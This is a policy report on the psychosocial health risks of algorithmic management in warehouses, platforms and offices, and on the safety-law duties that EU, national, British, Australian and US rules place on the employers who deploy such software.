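# Psychosocial harms of algorithmic management and what deployers owe workers

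## What algorithmic management is and how work can damage health

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work, such as drawing up rotas, assigning tasks, tracking progress and rating workers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms made the practice known, and employers in warehousing, call centres, banking, transport and healthcare have since adopted it, mostly to cut costs and errors. Researchers had linked long or irregular hours, a fast pace and a lack of say over the job to stress and illness well before software helped set these conditions.

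An ordinary warehouse shift can include most features of algorithmic management. Take a woman who picks grocery orders through a temp agency. On Sunday evening an app on her phone confirms her Monday shift, six until two, and removes the Thursday shift she had counted on, because the order forecast has dropped. On Monday a synthetic voice in her headset gives her an aisle, a shelf and a quantity. She reads back two digits from the shelf to confirm, picks the goods and hears the next location. She never sees the whole list, so she cannot choose her own route. The warehouse system time-stamps every confirmation, calculates her picks per hour and compares them with a target. A screen near the canteen ranks the team. By eleven she has fallen to 91% of target because she stopped to help a new colleague with a heavy case, and a supervisor walks over because his tablet has flagged the gap. The agency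 will take her score for the day into account when it fills next week's shifts.

The woman is invented, but her working conditions come from research. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025), a study of warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom, describes volatile hours, a structural reliance on agency staff, pick-by-voice systems, and software that allocates tasks and lets managers follow each worker's performance. Rankings, and scores that affect hours, are less common. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) cites a large EU survey in which 12% of workers reported automated benchmarking through leaderboards or dashboards, and 7% said they could lose shifts automatically because of their ratings.

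### What the software does, and how little of it need be AI

The OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* defines the practice as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate what human managers traditionally did. *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by European safety institutes, divides it into six functions: monitoring, goal setting, scheduling, performance rating, compensation and job termination. The picker's shift involves the first four. It also involves a softer form of termination, because an agency worker can stop being offered hours without being dismissed.

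Sources disagree about whether monitoring alone counts as algorithmic management. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treat digital monitoring as separate, and keep "algorithmic management" for software that also directs or evaluates people. The OECD includes software that only collects data about workers. This report uses the wider meaning because it is more useful for discussing health: a worker can feel pressure from a record of her speed whether or not a program acts on it.

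In conventional workplaces, unlike on most platforms, a human is usually still involved in managing workers. The supervisor in the example chooses what to say, but the software determines when he comes over and what he already believes about her morning.

None of this requires AI. A warehouse system could produce the supervisor's alert with one fixed rule that sends a message if a picker stays below 95% of target for thirty minutes. As Riso and colleagues explain, such "if-then" software applies set criteria and does not learn, which makes its decisions easier to trace and audit. AI-based systems find patterns in large amounts of data, use them to make predictions and can adapt as workers' behaviour changes. The tool also need not be designed for management. Joint Research Centre case studies in logistics and healthcare found that general-purpose tools, including WhatsApp, were routinely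 used to coordinate work.

Nobody seems to have properly counted what share of algorithmic management tools are AI. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) says the OECD found that most are not, but the OECD's own policy brief says only that the tools are "not necessarily AI-powered". Indirect evidence favours the stronger claim, at least for 2024. That year, 4.2% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI to automate workflows or assist decisions, according to Eurostat figures in Martín and colleagues, while 43.3% already had enterprise resource planning software, a common base for data-driven management, by 2023. The AI share has probably grown since. Product labels don't reliably show which tools are AI, because vendors keep the workings of their systems secret and have a commercial reason to call them AI.

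The distinction between AI and fixed rules matters in law because the EU AI Act covers only AI systems. It matters less to the picker, because a fixed rule can remove the pauses between tasks just as well as a neural network can.

### How common it is

In a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, 19% of EU employees reported that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours (*Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, 2026). Algorithmic management is most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage, and among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators. About a third of workers in financial services report automated monitoring. Workers managed this way are therefore at least as likely to have desk jobs as manual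 ones.

The OECD asked managers instead, 6,047 of them in six countries, and got far higher numbers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* puts the share of firms with at least one tool at 90% in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These totals hide most of what matters for stress. More than three quarters of US managers said that their firms provide ten or more of the fifteen tools on the OECD's list, whereas most Japanese adopters have only one type. The shares for single tools, as Martín and colleagues give them, show how differently firms use the software:

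| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor working time | 88% | 44% | 19% |
| monitor the speed of work | 72% | 15% | 7% |
| set targets for workers | 74% | 19% | 9% |
| reward good performance | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |
| show rankings to other staff | 50% | 7% | 3% |

A European firm with a rota program and an American firm that times, ranks and sanctions its staff by software both count as adopters.

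Although 79% of European firms have the tools, fewer than one employee in five reports any single function, largely because a firm counts as an adopter even if its tools cover only some of its staff. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and eight of them each run a scheduling program that covers 25 staff. Then 80% of firms have adopted algorithmic management, but 20% of workers are exposed to it. The OECD also counted any one of fifteen tools, including plain time recording, while Eurofound asked about three functions. And the OECD left out workplaces with fewer than 20 people, where such software is probably rarest.

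Employer surveys don't always produce high figures, though. In 2024, the EU's workplace safety agency surveyed more than 41,000 establishments, including small ones, and asked just two narrow questions on the subject. Riso and colleagues report that only 9% of those establishments said they used machines or computers to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically, and 7% to monitor performance or behaviour. Both figures are lower than what workers report.

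Worker surveys have their own problem, because people often don't know whether their workplace uses algorithmic management. When Holubová (2022), in *Algorithmic Management*, asked 1,395 respondents, about a third said that their workplace used such tools, a third believed it did not, and the rest could not say. A warehouse picker knows that she gets instructions through a headset, but she may well not know whether a planner or a program cancelled her Thursday shift.

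Question wording also affects the estimates, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found in telephone interviews that 24% of EU workers have their working time allocated automatically, more than double Eurofound's 10% for scheduling. Their question seemed stricter because it specified little or no human input. But it also mentioned tablets, smartphones and apps, so some people who only receive a manager's rota on a phone may have said yes, which could explain the higher figure. Eurofound's figures are the safer minimum estimate of how many people work under such systems, while the OECD's are better for estimating what tools managers have available.

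### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety specialists distinguish between hazard, risk and harm, which people confuse when they talk about "stressful software". A psychosocial hazard is a feature of how an employer organises or manages work, or of social relations there, that can harm mental or physical health. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm. Harm is the damage itself, such as exhaustion, a depressive episode or a torn shoulder.

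For the picker, a target that leaves no slack is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on other factors, such as how many hours she works under the target, whether she can pause, what happens when she misses it and whether the supervisor comes over to help or to warn. If she develops back pain, that is harm, and an employer who waits for it has missed the stage when prevention was easier. By the same reasoning, the software can be harmless. Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, stress that algorithmic management is not inherently detrimental and that its effects depend on its purpose and the organisation around it, but they add that the evidence for benefits to workers is still thin and largely theoretical.

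### Three models of work stress

Explaining why a feature of work is a hazard requires a theory of what makes work stressful. Occupational health has three standard theories, all of which predate algorithmic management. They point to different problems in the same work shift.

Robert Karasek's 1979 demand-control model classifies jobs by their demands and by how much control workers have. Demands are the pace, volume and difficulty of the work. Control, which Karasek called decision latitude, includes both the authority to decide how to do the job and the chance to use and develop skills. Karasek expected job strain, the combination of high demands and low control, to damage health. When workers have high control as well as high demands, the job is "active", which can be tiring but tends to bring learning and motivation. Jeffrey Johnson and Ellen Hall added social support to the model in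 1988 because they believed isolation makes strain worse.

The picker's morning is close to a textbook case of strain. Her target is high, the headset sets the order of her tasks, the job uses few of her skills, and the one act of mutual support in the shift lowered her score against target by nine points. Seeing the full list and planning her own route would change the job, even with the same number of picks, because she would control the order of her work.

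Karasek's theory suggests that control buffers the effect of demands, so workers with enough control would not be harmed by a heavy workload. Häusser and colleagues reviewed 83 studies in *Ten Years On* (2010) and found good support for separate effects of demands and control on well-being, but only weak support for the buffer. If they are right, an employer cannot offset a higher target by giving workers a little more choice.

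Johannes Siegrist's effort-reward imbalance model, from 1996, starts from reciprocity. People who put in a lot and get little back react with anger and frustration, and with the bodily stress that accompanies them. Rewards come in three kinds: money, status (promotion and job security) and esteem. Researchers measure the balance with a questionnaire and a ratio:

$$\text{ER ratio} = \frac{E}{R \times c}$$

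Here *E* is the sum of the answers on effort, *R* is the sum of the answers on reward, and *c* is the number of effort questions divided by the number of reward questions, which corrects for the different lengths of the two lists. A short version has three effort questions and seven reward questions, each with answers from 1 to 4, so *c* is 3/7. If the picker's effort answers add up to 11 and her reward answers to 14, the ratio is 11 / (14 × 3/7), or about 1.8. A value above 1 means effort outweighs reward. This cutoff is a convention for comparing groups, not a threshold for diagnosing individuals.

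Siegrist's model accounts for job insecurity, which Karasek's leaves out. If the warehouse let the picker plan her own route but still cancelled her shifts at a few days' notice, she would have more control but her work would still be insecure. Siegrist's model also explains why she stays. She may have no other offer, or she may be accepting a bad bargain now in the hope of a permanent contract. Even praise may lose value when software delivers it. Riso and colleagues describe a field experiment with 1,500 online workers in which people who received positive feedback from an algorithm worked less hard and less carefully than people who received identical feedback from a human manager.

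The job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues published in 2001, is the broadest of the three. It distinguishes demands, which require sustained physical or mental effort, from resources, which help a person cope and include autonomy, support, rest, information and fair feedback. Heavy demands drain energy and lead towards exhaustion and ill health, while good resources build motivation and can soften the effect of demands. Under this model, the warehouse software can also help workers. A headset that frees both hands and spares a newcomer from memorising the building is a resource. The cancelled Thursday and the public ranking are demands, and both can come from the same supplier.

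The model is so broad that almost any feature of a job fits under one of its two headings, so it works better as a checklist than as a way to predict which feature will cause harm. It also broadens the term "job strain". Eurofound uses the term for any situation in which demands exceed resources, whereas Karasek meant high demands combined with low control, so figures for one do not apply to the other.

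### From strain to illness and injury

Work can damage health through the body's normal response to pressure. The body releases adrenaline and cortisol, heart rate and blood pressure rise, and muscles tense. This does no harm if rest follows. But when the pressure returns every day without enough recovery, blood pressure can stay high, sleep suffers and low-grade inflammation develops. Over years, these all contribute to heart disease and depression. Unpredictable shifts add to the strain by directly disturbing sleep.

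Work can also damage health by changing how people behave. Tired people exercise less, and some smoke or drink more. People who are short of time skip breaks, lift without waiting for help and come to work ill. Some injuries occur without stress, because more lifts per hour put more load on the same tendons and discs. A fast pace can therefore hurt the picker's back through haste, muscle tension and repetition, and an investigator will rarely be able to separate the three afterwards.

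The best evidence linking job strain to disease comes from cohort studies, which question healthy people about their work and then follow them for years. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki and colleagues, 2012) pooled 13 European cohorts with 197,473 participants, recruited between 1985 and 2006, before the term "algorithmic management" was in use. About 15% had job strain in Karasek's sense. Over an average of seven and a half years, their rate of first heart attacks and coronary deaths was 1.23 times that of other participants (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37). Roughly 12 in every 1,000 participants had such an event, so the difference comes to about three extra cases per 1,000 people with strain. If the link is causal, strain accounted for about 3.4% of cases, far less than smoking does.

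The association with depression looks stronger, though its size is less certain. Madsen and colleagues, in *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression* (2017), combined six published studies and found a risk 1.77 times as high among people with job strain. They then analysed unpublished data on 120,221 people from 14 cohorts, counting only depression treated in hospital, and the figure fell to 1.27. Kivimäki and colleagues saw a similar drop for heart disease, from 1.43 in published data to 1.16 in unpublished data, which suggests that journals have favoured more striking results. For depression, part of the drop may instead come from counting only hospital-treated cases, since most people with depression are never treated in hospital for it.

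## Which health and safety duties apply to the employer

A psychosocial risk assessment starts with identifying the legal duty that requires it, because that duty determines which workers the employer must protect, what it must record and who can demand to see the result. Few of the relevant laws mention software. Most impose a general duty to protect health at work, and regulators and courts have had to decide whether it covers things like picking targets or rota apps.

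### The EU's Framework Directive

In the 27 member states of the European Union, employers' health and safety duties start with the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989), known as the Framework Directive. Member states had to write it into national law, so employers must comply with the national version. Article 5 makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Employers remain responsible even if they hire outside safety experts, and even though workers have their own obligation to take care.

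Article 6 lists nine principles of prevention. The right-hand column applies each one to the warehouse picker described earlier.

| Principle, in the directive's order | What it could mean for the picker |
|---|---|
| Avoid risks | Drop the public ranking, which the work does not need |
| Evaluate the risks that remain | Find out what the target does to people who work under it all week |
| Combat risks at source | Change the target instead of offering a stress course |
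| Adapt the work to the individual, especially monotonous or machine-paced work | Show her the whole list and let her plan her route |
| Adapt to technical progress | Switch to better software when it exists |
| Replace the dangerous with the less dangerous | Swap individual alerts for a team total at the end of the shift |
| Develop a coherent prevention policy covering technology, work organisation and social relationships | Assess the headset, the rota and the agency's scoring together |
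| Put collective measures before individual ones | Build slack into everyone's target before granting exemptions |
| Give workers appropriate instructions | Explain when she may pause, and that helping a colleague will not count against her |

The principles are only partly in order of priority. Avoiding a risk comes before evaluating it, and the eighth principle expressly gives collective measures priority over individual ones. But replacing a dangerous method comes sixth, although it often protects people better than the measures above it. The list does rule out a resilience app as the main response to a punishing target, because an app does not change the source of the risk and treats workers one at a time.

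The employer must assess the risks, including when it chooses work equipment, and keep the assessment on file with the protective measures it has chosen. It must also adjust those measures as circumstances change, so it may have to review them after a new target or a software update. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy for requiring employers to assess only certain risks. The court held that employers must assess all occupational risks, because these change as working conditions and research develop.

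While still planning a new technology, the employer must consult workers or their representatives about its consequences for health, working conditions and the working environment. Safety representatives can see the risk assessment, propose measures and complain to the labour inspectorate if they think the employer's measures are inadequate. The employer must also train workers when it introduces the technology, during working hours and at no cost to them. An employer that starts its risk assessment after installing a monitoring system has therefore already missed two obligations.

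The directive protects people whom an employer employs, but the picker works through an agency. A separate directive from 1991 makes the business that uses agency workers responsible, for the length of the assignment, for the working conditions that affect their health and safety. The warehouse is therefore responsible for the headset and the target. The agency keeps its own duties as her employer, which plausibly cover the app that cancels her shifts. Self-employed workers are worse off because safety law in most EU countries applies only to employees, as González Vázquez, Curtarelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Digitalisation and workers wellbeing*.

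### Why EU law covers psychosocial risk only by interpretation

The directive contains none of the terms "psychosocial risk", "stress" or "mental health". According to EUROGIP's *Prevention of Psychosocial Risks at Work* (2026), a comparative study by a French occupational-risk body, the European Commission published an interpretation in 2014 under which the general duties also apply to mental health, so employers must assess risks to it. In 2017 the Commission confirmed that reading, but conceded that the obligations needed clarifying and added that such complex risks were not easy to address through EU legislation.

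The directive needs little reinterpretation to cover algorithmic management. Article 6 requires employers to alleviate "work at a predetermined work-rate", a phrase that probably referred to assembly lines in 1989 but applies equally well to warehouse picking directed by a voice headset. Scheduling and rating fall under "organization of work". However, the directive gives no method for assessing psychosocial risk, so an inspector can easily fault an employer for having no assessment but has much less basis for faulting a poor one.

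Some other EU rules offer limited help. The 1990 directive on display screens requires employers to check workstations for "problems of mental stress", and its annex forbids them to use software that checks the quantity or quality of workers' work without the workers' knowledge. The 2024 Platform Work Directive and the AI Act cover parts of automated management. Employers' and workers' organisations signed EU-level agreements on work-related stress in 2004 and on harassment and violence in 2007. *Psychosocial risks, stress and mental health at work* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that neither agreement binds individual employers.

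### National law inside the EU

Member states may go further than the directive, and their approaches differ widely. EPRS's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) contrasts the statutory rules in Belgium, Sweden and Finland with Ireland's non-binding guidance.

Belgium has the most explicit definition of psychosocial risk. According to EUROGIP, its law on well-being at work defines the term as the probability of psychological harm, with or without physical harm, from work organisation, work content, working conditions, the physical surroundings or relationships at work. The definition covers only sources that the employer has an impact on and that "objectively pose a danger", so neither one worker's unhappiness nor a lack of complaints settles whether a risk exists. A Belgian warehouse operator would have to cover the target, the repetitive picking, the cancelled shifts and the leaderboard in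 its risk assessment.

Sweden regulates the "organizational and social work environment" and avoids the term "psychosocial risks" because it sounds too individual. Swedish employers must make sure that the tasks they assign do not create unhealthy workloads, which means matching resources to demands, much as the job demands-resources model suggests. Finland's 2002 safety act obliges an employer who learns that a workload endangers someone's health to find the causes and reduce it. Because this duty depends on what the employer knows, an employer whose software logs every pick and missed break would find it hard to plead ignorance.

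An Irish employer has the same general duty as any other in the EU, but has to consult guidance to find out what that duty requires on stress. Ignoring the guidance is not an offence in itself, but an employer that does so may be unable to show that it met the general duty. Spain is similar, except that its law on remote work expressly mentions psychosocial factors. Germany's safety act has included "psychological demands at work" since 2013, but does not prescribe how to assess them.

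Italy prescribes a method for assessing psychosocial risks. Every employer must look at three groups of factors: warning signs such as absence, turnover and complaints; the content of the work, including its pace; and its context, including autonomy. If this reveals a risk, the employer must act, and if that action fails, the employer must use questionnaires, interviews or focus groups. A firm with few resources can complete the first stage with a checklist. But an employer with low absence may never reach the stage of systematically asking workers how they feel.

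### Britain's duties and the international standard

British law also imposes a general duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to protect other people whom their business affects. Regulations from 1999 require employers to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, which firms with five or more employees must record. Employers that recognise a union must also consult its safety representatives in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technologies.

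"Reasonably practicable" means that an employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time and trouble of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The European Commission challenged Britain's use of the phrase as too lenient for the Framework Directive, but lost in 2007.

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes Management Standards that show what this means for stress. They cover six areas: demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. Each describes a state to aim for, such as employees being able to cope with the demands of their jobs and having somewhere to take concerns. The picker's headset raises problems of control, her target raises a problem of demands, and introducing the software is a change that the employer has to manage. The Standards are guidance, so an employer may use another method, but it still has to produce an adequate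 assessment.

A multinational might prefer ISO 45003, the 2021 international standard on psychosocial risk. It groups psychosocial risk factors into work organisation, social factors, and the work environment and equipment, and gives advice on assessment, consultation and review. It is not legally binding. Because it contains recommendations instead of requirements, no organisation can be certified to it, and a vendor's claim that a product is "ISO 45003 certified" is false. According to EUROGIP, France and Germany chose to leave it out of their national collections of standards, and European trade unions object that laws and negotiation suit the subject better than a standard they have no guaranteed role in drafting.

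### Australia and the New South Wales amendment

Australia has binding regulations on psychosocial hazards. Under the model rules that most of its jurisdictions have adopted, a business must eliminate psychosocial risks where reasonably practicable and otherwise minimise them. When choosing measures, it must consider how long, how often and how severely the hazard affects workers, and how hazards interact. Interactions are relevant to algorithmic management because a high target and an unpredictable rota may do more harm together than either alone. The duty falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", not just on employers, and protects workers whose activities the business influences or directs.

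New South Wales has gone further by explicitly covering software in its work health and safety law. In 2022 a committee of the state's upper house recommended regulating the allocation of work by code and apps, according to *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke. Parliament passed the amendment in February 2026. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", so there is no need to decide whether a fixed rule counts as AI.

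The amendment does two things, as Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, explained to members of the employers' organisation Business NSW: it widens the existing primary duty and creates a new one specific to these systems. Under the new section 21A, a business must ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that allocating work by such a system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that left the lower house, names four risks that the business must consider:

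- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable performance metrics
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The upper house then changed some of the bill's rights, obligations and dates, but LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, a lawyers' guide to the final Act, lists the same four subjects. The bill does not define "excessive" or "unreasonable", so a business will have to justify its own figures until courts or the regulator supply some.

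Union officials who hold a workplace entry permit also gain the right to require reasonable help to inspect a system when they suspect a breach. They must give at least 48 hours' but no more than 14 days' notice.

The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but by April only its provisions on guidelines and reviews were in force, according to the regulator SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The rest begins by proclamation. The regulator expects the proclamation to follow its guidelines on inspections, but the law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the core duties to start without them. An employer in the state needs to check which provisions are now in force, though the older psychosocial regulations apply to its software either way.

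### The United States: a narrow duty and state quota laws

American federal law offers much less. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. To win a case, the government must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause harm of that severity, and that a feasible remedy was available. Anxiety or exhaustion will rarely count as serious physical harm. Back and shoulder injuries caused by the pace of work can, and federal inspectors relied on the clause when they cited Amazon warehouses in 2023. No specific federal rule covers these harms, since Congress repealed a general ergonomics standard in 2001, months after the government issued it.

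Several US states have passed laws on warehouse quotas. California's took effect in 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed. California's law applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, counting agency staff. It requires employers to describe in writing each quota and the consequences of missing it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. A worker who believes a quota has done this can demand the last 90 days of their own speed data. In Minnesota, an injury rate at least 30% above the industry average also prompts a state investigation.

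The picker would get more information under California's law than under most European laws, but she would not get a psychosocial risk assessment. California's law also does not limit the pace of work, so a quota that allows time for every legally required break can still exhaust her.

### What the European Parliament voted for in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose binding EU rules on psychosocial risk. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. The Commission has three months, until early January 2027, to set out what it will do or explain a refusal. It is already preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject.

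MEPs want employers to regularly assess psychosocial risks and draw up action plans on problems such as excessive workload, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026). They also want the EU to recognise that such risks can cause occupational diseases, and they want workers who fall ill to have a right to a supported return. Their most relevant request here is that employers assess psychosocial risks with workers and their representatives before introducing automated monitoring or decision-making. Employers would also have to keep algorithmic management from creating excessive burdens or monitoring, and ensure human oversight.

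Much of this spells out what the Framework Directive already implies. The committee's draft went further by including a legal presumption that certain health problems were caused by work. Williams Jimenez (2026) reports in *Parliament Has Spoken* that the full Parliament dropped the presumption and asked for an impact assessment before any legislation. Erne (2026) writes in *Burnout* that employers' federations had sought to remove every reference to new EU law.

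### Why the duty belongs with the deployer

All these regimes place the main duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the software. The deployer controls the hazard, holds the data and benefits from the software's use. These facts all support giving it the main duty, though not equally.

Control is the most important reason for placing the duty on the employer. The warehouse operator sets the target, decides how many people work each shift and chooses whether a missed target leads to help or a warning. Even if the vendor has fixed some settings, the operator chose to buy the product and can stop using it. The picker can do none of this. A duty to prevent harm makes sense only for someone with the power to prevent it, which is also why the Belgian definition covers only factors on which the employer has an impact.

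The point about data is weaker. An employer can usually compare speed records with sick leave, overtime and accident reports, which no single worker can do. But the vendor may hold the raw records and show the employer only a dashboard. The employer therefore has reason to write data access into the purchase contract. This problem hardly weakens the case for the duty, because the employer negotiates that contract and the workers do not.

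Taking the gain matters for a different reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faster target earns a warehouse €100,000 a year and causes €150,000 of harm through injuries, illness and lost earnings. If the warehouse bears only €40,000 of the harm, it comes out €60,000 ahead, while everyone taken together is €50,000 worse off. In general, where *G* is the employer's gain, *H* the total harm and *s* the share of the harm that the employer pays, a purely profit-seeking employer will adopt the target whenever

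$$G > sH$$

although the change is worthwhile overall only if *G* is greater than *H*. A duty that inspectors enforce narrows the gap. Higher insurance premiums for harmful employers could in theory do the same, but they work badly for depression or heart disease, which may take years to appear and have several causes.

OSHwiki, an occupational safety encyclopedia run by the EU's safety agency, gives an estimate of €44.7 billion to €103.1 billion for the cost of depression attributable to psychosocial risks at work, based on EU data from 2015. Job strain and bullying accounted for the highest costs. Nobody knows how much of the total comes from software, so the figure supports a general duty on psychosocial risk more than any special rule for algorithms.

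### Do workers accept the risk in exchange for pay?

Economists have argued since Adam Smith that unpleasant or dangerous jobs have to pay more. On this view, a warehouse picker who takes a fast-paced job at a higher wage has made a bargain, and a safety duty overrides her choice.

The bargain depends on conditions that algorithmic management tends to undermine. The worker needs to know the risk, but Holubová found that many workers cannot say whether their workplace uses such tools at all. She also needs other job offers and terms that stay fixed, but an employer can raise a software target the week after she signs. Part of the burden also falls on her family and the health service, who did not agree to the bargain.

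The laws described here require employers to remove the risks they reasonably can, and allow them to pay extra for whatever demands remain. They do not ban fast work with a bonus attached. Some people like such work, and a ban would harm them.

Employers' organisations make the point more carefully in *Joint statement on psychosocial risks in the workplace* (2026), published by EuroCommerce, the European retail and wholesale federation. The statement calls for "shared responsibility" between employers and workers, citing Article 13 of the Framework Directive and research suggesting that a person's attitude to stress affects how much harm it does. Article 13 does oblige workers to take care of themselves, but only "as far as possible" and in line with their training and instructions. Under Article 5, workers' obligations do not reduce the employer's responsibility. Differences between people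 do not excuse the employer either, because the directive requires employers to adapt the work to the individual.

### Does the vendor know the system better?

The vendor often knows more about the system than the employer does. It wrote the code, has seen it run at other sites and may refuse to disclose how the system calculates a score. The vendor is best placed to prevent harm from the design itself, such as a default alert after thirty slow minutes.

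The same program can be harmless in one warehouse and harmful in another. The vendor does not know that the second site is four people short, has longer aisles or uses scores to hand out shifts. Moving the whole duty to the vendor would leave nobody responsible for those conditions. Holding Redlich similarly reads the New South Wales law as keeping the business responsible for safety risks that result when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work.

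The objection justifies adding duties for vendors, but it doesn't justify relieving employers of theirs. Safety law already places duties on makers of machinery, who must design it safely and supply instructions. Meanwhile, employers have to ask vendors what their software measures and what prompts it to instruct a worker. If a vendor will not explain this, the employer cannot evaluate the risk when choosing the equipment, as Article 6 requires, and should buy something else.

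### Is the duty too vague, or too costly for small firms?

BusinessEurope (2025), the main EU employers' federation, lists the lack of a clear definition as the first challenge and stresses that mental ill health can have many causes. The EuroCommerce statement supports prevention but calls current EU law "fit for purpose". It argues that no recognised scientific method can set thresholds for psychosocial risk or establish what made a particular person ill, and that research relies too heavily on workers' self-reports. It also questions whether stricter national laws have improved mental health, and warns that action plans and reporting duties will overwhelm small firms without a legal or personnel department. It favours better enforcement, practical guidance and agreements between employers and unions.

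Nobody can name a number of picks per hour above which depression begins, but a duty to assess and reduce a risk does not require one. Similarly, an employer does not need to know the exact weight that will injure a particular back before it buys a hoist. The difficulty of proving what made one person ill is a good argument against presuming that work was the cause, and Parliament dropped that presumption. It is a weaker argument against prevention, which deals with groups. The cohort studies of job strain found higher rates of heart disease and of depression treated in hospital. Those outcomes do not depend on a questionnaire, although the measure of strain did.

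The objection that self-reports are too subjective for a risk assessment is weakest under algorithmic management, because the software records pace, pauses, alerts and rota changes as they happen. An employer that trusts this data enough to give a worker a warning can hardly dismiss it as too subjective for a risk assessment.

Calling psychosocial duties too unclear to define is also somewhat at odds with calling the present law adequate. If the Framework Directive already covers these risks, employers already owe the assessment, and the dispute is over how much detail a new law should add. The evidence is thin on both sides. The EuroCommerce signatories cite a 2024 Commission peer review in support of existing law. Williams Jimenez draws nearly the opposite lesson from two Commission peer reviews, in which some member states considered general duties insufficient but also found that legislation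 achieves little without enforcement, a point on which the two sides agree.

Cost is a fair concern for a shop with eight staff and a rota app, though the statement gives no figure. The law already lets member states set lighter paperwork for smaller firms, but in 2002 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany over an exemption that spared employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping a documented assessment. Williams Jimenez would still apply the rules to small firms, but with simpler tools, less documentation and advice before penalties.

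Small firms can manage with that kind of help. *Preventing psychosocial risks in Europe* (Carta, Skubiejūtė and colleagues, 2026) describes a Belgian woodworking firm with 15 workers that took part in a project offering an online quick scan and conversation guides, and a construction firm with 25 that chose from a menu of training and coaching. Carta and colleagues picked their cases as successful or innovative examples, and industry bodies supported both firms, so a small employer without such help may find the task much harder. This is a reason to fund the support, because a worker whose rota changes overnight needs the assessment just as much in a small firm as in a large one.

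## What platform, AI and data protection laws add

General safety law covers a picking target or a rota app only because regulators and courts interpret it that way. Three EU laws deal with management software more directly. The Platform Work Directive applies to digital labour platforms, the AI Act to AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to personal data. A scheduling program can fall under all three or only one, depending on who runs it and how it works.

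### The platform directive's health and safety article

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has unusually explicit safety rules for algorithmic management. Under Article 12, a platform must evaluate the accident, psychosocial and ergonomic risks that its automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers. It must then assess whether the systems' safeguards are adequate for workers' actual conditions, and introduce preventive and protective measures.

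For example, a food courier's app might allow twelve minutes for a delivery that takes fourteen in the rain, and give her a worse choice of shifts the next week if she is late. She may risk an accident by riding through a red light to save time. The time pressure and the threat of worse shifts are psychosocial hazards, and hurrying upstairs with a heavy bag strains her back. All three problems come from the same time estimate. A pop-up reminding her to ride safely would be a poor safeguard because she would still have only twelve minutes. Allowing more time in bad weather would address the cause.

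Drivers told Human Rights Watch researchers that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

Article 12 also forbids platforms from using these systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or their physical and mental health. A platform cannot comply with this ban just by documenting the pressure in a risk assessment. But the directive does not define "undue", and the word implies that some pressure is acceptable.

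Inspectors can draw on the preamble, where the European Union lists ways algorithms intensify work: closer monitoring, a faster pace, shorter gaps between tasks and work outside normal hours. It also links stress and anxiety to insecurity and a lack of influence over tasks, much as Karasek and Siegrist did. Courts can use the preamble to interpret the ban, but it cannot set a maximum number of deliveries per hour.

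Article 12 also applies to software that only supports a human's decision, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a dispatcher approve the app's suggestions. The platform also keeps its duties when it uses an outside vendor.

Other articles add procedural duties. A platform must:

- tell workers about changes to its systems that affect their working conditions before it makes them
- evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved
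- give the staff who oversee the system the authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal for doing so
- have a human take any decision to suspend or close an account
- consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system, and pay for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country

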